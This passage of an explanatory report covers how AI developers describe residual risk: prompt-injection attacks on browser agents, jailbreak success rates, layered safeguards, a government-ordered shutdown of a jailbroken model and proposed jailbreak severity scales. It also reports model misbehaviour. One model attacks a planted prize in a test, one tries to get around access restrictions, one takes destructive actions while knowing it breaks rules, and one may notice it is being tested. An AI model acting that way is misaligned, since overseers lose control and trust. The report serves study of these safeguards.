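OpenAI comes closest to the open-input argument when it writes about agents, models that take actions such as clicking links or sending emails. ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with a built-in agent. Its main weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an "effectively unbounded surface area" for these attacks, including attachments, calendar invitations and any page on the web. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and followed its instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

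In the same post, OpenAI also says the risk remains because attackers adapt. It compares prompt injection to scams and thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Decoder objected that this comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can fix its agent. This is a fair point about who should do the work, and OpenAI does advise users to stay logged out of websites when they can. But it doesn't weaken the prediction. Scams survive because scammers change their methods, and people who attack agents can do the same.

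OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable public model, says that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist "for any deep learning based model". This is a better reason for thinking perfect safety is unattainable than the number of possible prompts, which doesn't by itself rule out a proof of safety. However, OpenAI offers it as a judgement and doesn't argue for it.

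Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes from internal and external red-teaming that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners.

Developers also acknowledge failures that occur without an attacker. In August 2025, after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The company acknowledged that harmful content sometimes got through because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". It also said that safeguards can become "less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might at first give a suicidal user a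 hotline number but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

This weakness seems at least partly fixable. The Decoder later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), this time to catch risk that emerges gradually. So a limitation that a developer describes may be one that further work can fix.

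OpenAI and Anthropic also say that safety measures can conflict with usefulness. OpenAI wrote that a browser agent's generality makes it useful but also broadens its risks. In the Astra card, OpenAI calls account restrictions "a coarse tool" because the same cybersecurity knowledge serves defenders and attackers. Anthropic advises that Fable 5's precautions may interfere with legitimate work, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

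The last reason is that the science of testing is unsettled. OpenAI once gave a few staff access to an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. OpenAI concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" real use. This is close to the open-input argument, but it leads to a practical recommendation to release a model to a few people first and be ready to withdraw it.

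### Failure rates

Developers describe the remaining risk most precisely when they report a failure rate on a stated set of tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on Astra. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across the different kinds of harmful action. The estimate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%.

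Astra resisted these attacks much better than Sol, but someone with 15 tries would still have about a one-in-twelve (8.5%) chance of succeeding. The share of all emails that hijack the agent should be lower, because most emails contain no attack and Gray Swan had picked strong ones.

A reader also can't work out how often attacks would succeed with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the figures for ten and a hundred would have been about 38% and 99%. The actual success rate rose more slowly, probably because some attacks work easily while others hardly ever do.

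The setting can matter even more, so accurate figures for the same model can differ widely. VentureBeat took figures from the system card of the next version, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection failed all 200 times. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

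A system can still be vulnerable when no attack succeeds in testing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. The headline therefore overstates what the tests can show. In Gray Swan's more general test, 2.0% of attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts.

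OpenAI's researchers gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier prize inside the testing system. A well-behaved model should leave that prize alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. Another of its tests supports the warning. When an access restriction blocked Astra's work, the model tried to get around it in 19% of runs.

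The choice of prompts can also exaggerate an improvement. On one fixed set of jailbreaks about biological risks, Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI explains that attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were to be expected. Almost any new model would look good by comparison. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used in Astra's training. It also tested Astra with attackers that adjust to each reply and reports an improvement there too, which is better evidence than the result on the fixed set.

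### Grades and thresholds

Anthropic summarises some risks in words. Its system cards grade "alignment risk", which is roughly the risk that the model itself will act against people's intentions. In the summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, Anthropic rated this risk "low". On 25 June it changed the rating to "very low" to match the detailed assessment later in the card. The correction was harmless, but it shows that readers can do little with such a grade. Because the grade had no number to support it, people outside the company could have noticed the mistake only by comparing the two passages.

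A model's risk can also rise while its grade stays the same. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". "Very low" must therefore cover a range of risks, and readers can't tell whether this model's risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, sets seemingly firm thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is its first model to reach that level.

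OpenAI compared Astra's scores on four biology tests with provisional thresholds for the Critical level, and Astra fell below all of them. In one test, the model had to predict how mutations would change the activity of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40 out of 1, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI admits that choosing the threshold was difficult and says it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A different panel might have chosen 0.35, which Astra would have exceeded.

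The result also depends on the quality of the test. OpenAI retired an older test in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one would, from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true".

Thresholds measure what a model can do, not the risk that remains once the safeguards are on. A model could reach Critical with excellent safeguards, or stay well below it with none. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how close the decision was. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 level), but not as having crossed CB-2, which concerns new ones. The company calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced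 attackers.

### Red-teaming and the case for release

Developers also report how hard they tried to break a model. Anthropic says that thousands of hours of work turned up no universal jailbreak for Fable's cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took about 200,000 hours of computing on the equivalent of an A100, a widely used AI chip. One such chip would need about 23 years to do this, and the figure excludes the computing that the attacking models used.

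This shows serious effort, but readers can't calculate a discovery rate from it. The searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing cyberattacks. OpenAI says it took measures against these jailbreaks but doesn't say how many it found. Each would have taken about 100,000 hours to find on average if there were two, or about 1,000 hours if there were 200.

Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and how well the model still works afterwards. OpenAI told these testers at which stage a safeguard had blocked them. Ordinary attackers don't get that information, so this result is stronger evidence that the safeguards work. But OpenAI doesn't say how long the four companies spent, or whether they found lesser jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria.

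A safety case uses such evidence to support each step of an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The internal Safeguards Report on Astra serves a similar purpose, and OpenAI has published a summary. For cybersecurity, it starts with three possible disasters: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It then describes the safeguards and tests, and reports that OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards "sufficient for Astra's public launch".

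This form lets readers see the assumptions and question them. On biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer because its hypothesis is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. Suppose a project needs five harmful answers, and each request has a 10% chance of getting through. Someone who asks for each answer once has a one in 100,000 chance of getting all five. But a universal jailbreak could deliver all five together, so the argument depends on the defence against universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI says are likely to exist.

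Readers can't check the final step. The company reasonably withholds details that might help attackers, but the summary also omits how much remaining risk would have been too much.

### What three layers are worth

Both developers rely on defence in depth. Using the example of three safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful prompts, the table shows how much the value of this approach depends on whether the safeguards fail independently.

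| How the three layers fail | Share of harmful prompts that get past all three | Out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% of prompts defeat every layer, and the layers miss the rest independently | about 1.1% | about 10,700 |
| The same prompts defeat every layer | 10% | 100,000 |

Each layer has the same failure rate on its own in all three rows. In the middle row, a small group of prompts that get past every layer is enough to make the whole system's failure rate ten times higher than the figure obtained by multiplying the layers' failure rates together.

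For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Developing safeguards separately helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs.

In some two-stage systems, the stages' miss rates don't multiply, because a harmful response gets through if either stage misses it. In Astra's monitoring for misuse, fast classifiers first check whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Only if one of them flags it does a slower model check whether the content should be blocked. If each stage misses 10% of what reaches it, the pair lets through 19%, which is worse than either alone. The arrangement saves computing, and it reduces false alarms because both stages must flag a message before the system blocks it. If each wrongly flagged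 1% of harmless messages, independently, the pair would block only one in 10,000. OpenAI reduces misses at the first stage by using several classifiers, any of which can trigger the second.

The figures that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 give a rough idea of how much extra safeguards help against a persistent attacker. By the 200th attempt on the graphical interface, the safeguards had lowered the success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. This is a real gain, but the reduction of about a quarter is much smaller than the nine tenths one might expect from an independent layer that missed 10% of successful attacks. With 200 attempts, an attacker has many chances to find one that passes both the model and the safeguards.

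Safety layers can also do different jobs. A classifier that misses one harmful prompt may catch the next, and staff can then close the account. This makes a long campaign of misuse harder even when no single layer is very accurate, but it doesn't protect a user who could be harmed by the first answer.

### What the disclosures leave out

To judge the remaining risk, a reader would want to know how many cases a figure covers, how serious the failures were, how much the safeguards hinder harmless users and whether anyone was harmed. Developers report this information unevenly.

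Developers often claim improvements without giving the underlying figures. OpenAI says that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The overview doesn't give either number of flags, and the system card adds only that such behaviour is very rare. In 2025 OpenAI similarly wrote that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with an earlier model, without giving the rate for either. A 25% reduction could mean a fall from 4% to 3% or from 40% to 30%.

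The Astra card contains many absolute rates, but OpenAI warns repeatedly that they come from deliberately difficult tests and don't represent ordinary traffic. The warning is correct, but most users would like to know the rate in ordinary traffic. OpenAI couldn't have measured that rate for Astra before release, although it could have for Sol, which people were already using.

OpenAI's card for Astra is better on severity. One set of tests placed Astra in realistic office software with confusing instructions. Under the default policy on when to ask for confirmation, OpenAI found unwanted outcomes in 3.0% of cases overall. In the tests for particular dangers, the rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions, 4.5% for data leaks and 0.0% for destructive actions. The card therefore shows which kinds of failure remain, but not how much money a typical unauthorised transaction would cost.

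Even a clear severity label depends on who applies it. In OpenAI's own tests, 99.8% of Astra's responses to the most severe biological prompts were safe. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran a different test on a version of Astra with safeguards, which refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The results are compatible because the prompts were different and OpenAI judges responses by its own policy, but someone who saw only OpenAI's figure might think the problem was almost solved. SecureBio has also pointed out that the answers a model does give vary greatly in risk.

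The same tests show that Astra wrongly refuses more harmless biology requests, which OpenAI's overview leaves out. The rate doubled from 1.1% to 2.2% in OpenAI's system card, where the company acknowledges a slight regression, and rose from 1% to 4.7% in SecureBio's test. Astra may still be what OpenAI calls a "Pareto improvement" overall, meaning that it handles unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones.

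Safeguards block much more legitimate work in cybersecurity, where workers often need to write a small attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under the standard safeguards, compared with 92% under the safeguards for vetted users in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Much of the public version's safety therefore comes from refusing work that some users request for legitimate reasons.

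Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refuse harmless requests on topics such as users' wellbeing, but it admits that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely dealt with this by changing the hidden instructions on claude.ai. That change protects people who talk to Claude there, but other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions and may not include it.

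None of these figures measures actual harm. Developers can see what their chatbots write, but usually not what a person does next, and test results can't show that either. OpenAI's 2025 post refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without giving a number.

Documents also tend to contain fewer caveats the closer they are to advertising. The Filipino edition of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces the model as the most intelligent and best-aligned in the world, while the system card's summary claims only that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also warns that its alignment results are harder to interpret because the model may notice that it is being tested, a warning missing from the matching paragraph of the safety overview. Still, the overview does disclose that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

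Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, another launch page, describes Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low" and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and refers readers to the system card for details. The card reports that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. It also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that Anthropic's analysis of its internal state suggests it recognises at the time that it is breaking the rules.

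## What happened when the US government objected to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 after learning of a single jailbreak, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic restored it nearly three weeks later with a new classifier aimed at that jailbreak. The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had got past a safeguard but disagreed about how much this mattered. The industry has since been trying to agree on a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

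### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, so without its safeguards Fable would give the public Mythos's hacking abilities, which Anthropic says exceed those of all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

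Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker might use) and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the White House asked for them.

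Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that the bypass was narrow. Politico reported that during one call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. It was an export control, a legal restriction on foreign access to sensitive technology, and it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute,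 and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59pm.

Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the government had designated the company a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after it refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. The White House denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

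### What the two sides said

Anthropic explained its position that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that perfect jailbreak resistance is probably not possible for any provider today, and predicted that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. It had aimed to make narrow jailbreaks the only ones that were easy to develop, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down any attack that succeeded. For that purpose it had started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy it said was costly because some customers disliked it.

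Anthropic said the reported technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow jailbreak set a standard that would essentially halt new releases across the industry if applied to everyone.

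The public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. Officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused. The government then issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and he thought a bypass that let people use such a weapon had to be serious.

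Semafor reported that the government was also motivated by a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access. It could not establish what evidence the government had for this, and Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Accounts of the talks conflict. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Both accounts could be true if the earlier calls concerned a jailbreak that officials had not yet described as a national security matter, but no public record of the calls shows whether they did.

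If Sacks's account is right, the government asked Anthropic to close one gap. The impossibility of perfect safeguards is not a good objection to that request, though it would be to a demand for safeguards that nobody could circumvent. Anthropic's warning about halting the industry is also convincing if each new jailbreak is grounds for a recall, because researchers will keep finding them.

How serious the bypass was depends largely on what other models could do. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. If that is right, this use of the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing they couldn't have got from a weaker model.

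Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, similarly said that the contents of Amazon's paper "should never have triggered an export control", as quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Willison recommended her post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

This is strong evidence about the software flaws Amazon reported, but it doesn't address all of the officials' worry. Because the technique was tried on easy flaws, it's unclear whether it would also have worked on hard ones, which Fable might find and Haiku would not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the reported cases. Anthropic also describes the finding as routine defensive work, which fits the search for flaws better than the exploit code. Under the rules Anthropic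 published in July, Fable 5 is supposed to block the automatic generation of exploits, even simple ones.

### What brought the model back

That weekend, senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington to meet White House officials, according to Nolan's source. Over the next two weeks, the company went through the report with the government and Amazon. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June, the government approved access to it for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

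Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the software notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. In the few cases that get through, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. However, the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

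So the government accepted an imperfect fix. The 99% figure also applies only to this technique, and someone may find a variation that the classifier doesn't detect.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If they did, that supports Anthropic's side more than the government's, because the earlier version was the one that had led to the shutdown. But this is Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in the wording.

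The government may have relented for reasons besides the classifier. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks were spent working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have been harder if the government might switch off its models at any time. Nobody outside the talks can say how much each factor mattered.

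Tests after the return support the narrower claim that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak broadly. The non-profit FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques and found no universal jailbreak, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI describes the attacks as a basic set, so the tests don't show what a skilled attacker could do with new techniques.

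### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's main technical defence was that Amazon's technique had reached only the "safety margin", the requests that Fable 5 blocks even though they are probably harmless. The company needs this margin because much of cybersecurity is "dual use", meaning that it helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic divided requests into four categories in the July post that set out its rules.

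| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
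| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing security updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

To illustrate the margin with invented numbers, suppose a simplified classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and most harmful requests score above 50.

1. If the developer blocks only requests that score above 50, some harmful ones that look milder than they are will get through.
2. The developer therefore lowers the cut-off to 30. Most requests between 30 and 50 are harmless, but the classifier now blocks them too. This band is the safety margin.
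3. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In this example, that could mean lowering the cut-off to 15.
4. An attacker finds a disguise that takes 25 points off any request. A request for ransomware that would have scored 90 now scores 65, and the classifier still blocks it. A request to look for simple flaws drops from 35 to 10 and gets through.

The attacker in the last step got past the classifier but gained only something that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in that class. An 80-point disguise would also get the ransomware request through. If it worked for only one specific task, Anthropic would call it a narrow harmful jailbreak rather than a universal one.

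The margin blocks many harmless requests because they are so much more common than harmful ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and that with a lower cut-off the classifier blocks 99.5% of harmful requests instead of 95%, but also 2% of harmless ones instead of 0.1%. Out of a million requests, it then stops 45 more harmful ones and about 19,000 more harmless ones. If each user sends one request, that frustrates more than 400 users for each additional harmful request stopped.

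A margin also protects only against disguises that lower a request's score by less than the margin's width. A jailbreak won't necessarily lower every score by the same amount, and one that cut the ransomware request's score from 90 to 5 would get past the margin.

The line between the two dual-use categories is also hard to apply. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that other models can find, but not those that only Fable can. A request to examine a piece of code may read the same in both cases, because the user often doesn't know what flaws the code contains. It helps that the classifiers can check the response as well as the request, but someone still has to judge whether another model could have found the same flaw. This makes it harder to be sure that a jailbreak now confined to the margin will stay there when someone uses it on different code.

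### From "can it be jailbroken?" to "how bad is this jailbreak?"

Anthropic and the government had no common scale for rating Amazon's finding. In July Anthropic published a draft of one, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the draft was based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which ordinary software flaws to fix first. The newsletter described the draft as a sign that AI developers had reached a conclusion that security teams had reached years earlier.

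The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

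The assessor scores capability gain first, giving up to 4 for output that matches the work of experts or greatly speeds it up. If the score is 0, the assessor stops there and assigns the jailbreak the lowest level, CJS-0 or "Informational". Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the sum into a level, up to CJS-4 or "Critical". Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if a narrow jailbreak uncovers a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

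Anthropic illustrated the first criterion, capability gain, with Log4Shell, a well-known vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the vulnerability and the attacker would gain much less from the model's help.

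The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, which followed in November, is very similar. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each of four criteria from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood.

| Criterion | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
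| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Gives a novice an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores to reach a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating.

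The table gives plausible scores for an invented jailbreak at three stages. At the first stage, the jailbreak gets a chatbot to find flaws in home routers that public tools miss. It works on several makes of router but not for any other kind of task. An expert has to guide the model through many attempts, and the researcher who found the technique spent weeks on it.

| Stage | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum out of 12 |
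|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher reports it privately | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Someone publishes an automated version | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Free scanners learn to find the same flaws | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The sum of 7 in the last row is misleading, because a jailbreak with no capability gain is of no concern under the framework, however easy it is to use. The Forum adds that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. Developers should handle such a jailbreak through their usual policies and security ratings.

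Scoring the Fable jailbreak on either scale would have shown that the two sides disagreed mostly about the first criterion, capability gain. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique added no capability, so the other three scores didn't matter. On Sacks's account, it gave access to Mythos's abilities, which would put it at or near the top. Officials and the company could then have argued about what the technique produces on code where weaker models find nothing, which further tests can answer.

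### Objections to the scales

One objection is that developers wrote both scales. A company that scores jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to score them low, and the criterion that can end the scoring depends on comparisons that the company is likely to run itself. Under the rules that Anthropic drafted a few weeks after the dispute, the jailbreak that led to its model's shutdown would probably have rated CJS-0, at least on Anthropic's own evidence. Still, it is sensible to measure a jailbreak by what an attacker gains from it, and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the problem, was among the partners working on the draft.

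*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal for the United States, objects to companies deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Under the proposal, NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check compliance. This would reduce the companies' conflict of interest, although the Fable case suggests that a government can also act on a judgement it doesn't explain.

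The moving baseline also has a drawback. Whenever a company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in another model scores lower, because attackers can already get them. That is reasonable for a developer deciding which vulnerability to fix first, but a government tracking the overall danger could see severity scores fall while attackers become more capable.

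An older score from 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of AI vulnerabilities, has no such baseline. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is calculated as follows:

10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it adapts to + 0.3 × average fidelity of the output)

0DIN gives a score of 6.95 to an example jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on every chatbot would score 10, even if the answers were already in any library. The Forum would give that jailbreak a zero for capability gain. 0DIN's score shows how widely a technique defeats safeguards, which helps people repair them, but it gives little indication of how much harm would follow.

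Discoverability is also hard to score, because the same technique can meet the criteria for both the lowest and the highest score. In Anthropic's draft, a technique gets 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. Amazon reported its finding in confidence, but Jassy was already discussing it with officials two days after Fable's release, so other people might have found it quickly too.

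A scale is also of little use if developers never hear about the jailbreaks. Outside researchers argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the current ways of reporting jailbreaks don't work. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

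The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 for now. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026, and Kumari reports that it plans to test the framework on a range of jailbreaks. Even a well-tested scale would not settle who may order a model off the market, or at what score. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

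## What must a developer show to claim its chatbot is safer than a competitor's?

A developer must show that its chatbot fails less often than the competitor's, or does less harm when it fails, when both are tested in the same way. The difference must also be too large to be explained by chance. The developer doesn't have to show that its own chatbot is safe.

A developer can sound as if it is contradicting itself when it says perfect safety is unattainable but claims to be safer than its competitors. On the evening of the Fable shutdown, Anthropic wrote that perfect jailbreak resistance is probably impossible today. In the same list of points, it wrote that tests had shown Fable's safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model".

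### How an imperfect product can be safer

Doctors routinely say that one treatment works better than another without claiming that it saves everyone. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe an imaginary trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the usual one. Researchers can estimate two chatbots' failure rates from samples of prompts, just as they can estimate these survival rates from samples of patients.

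Developers who say that perfect safety is impossible are using the worst-case standard. Once two chatbots have both been jailbroken, both have failed that standard, so it can't be used to rank them. To claim that its chatbot is safer, a developer needs a measure that comes in degrees, such as a failure rate or the number of hours skilled testers need to find a jailbreak. Anthropic's two claims use different measures, so both could be true.

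Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, think many published comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They examine attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful response. For a comparison to be valid, they argue, the two rates must stand for quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled. They found well-cited jailbreak studies that make a similar mistake.

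### What the claim has to specify

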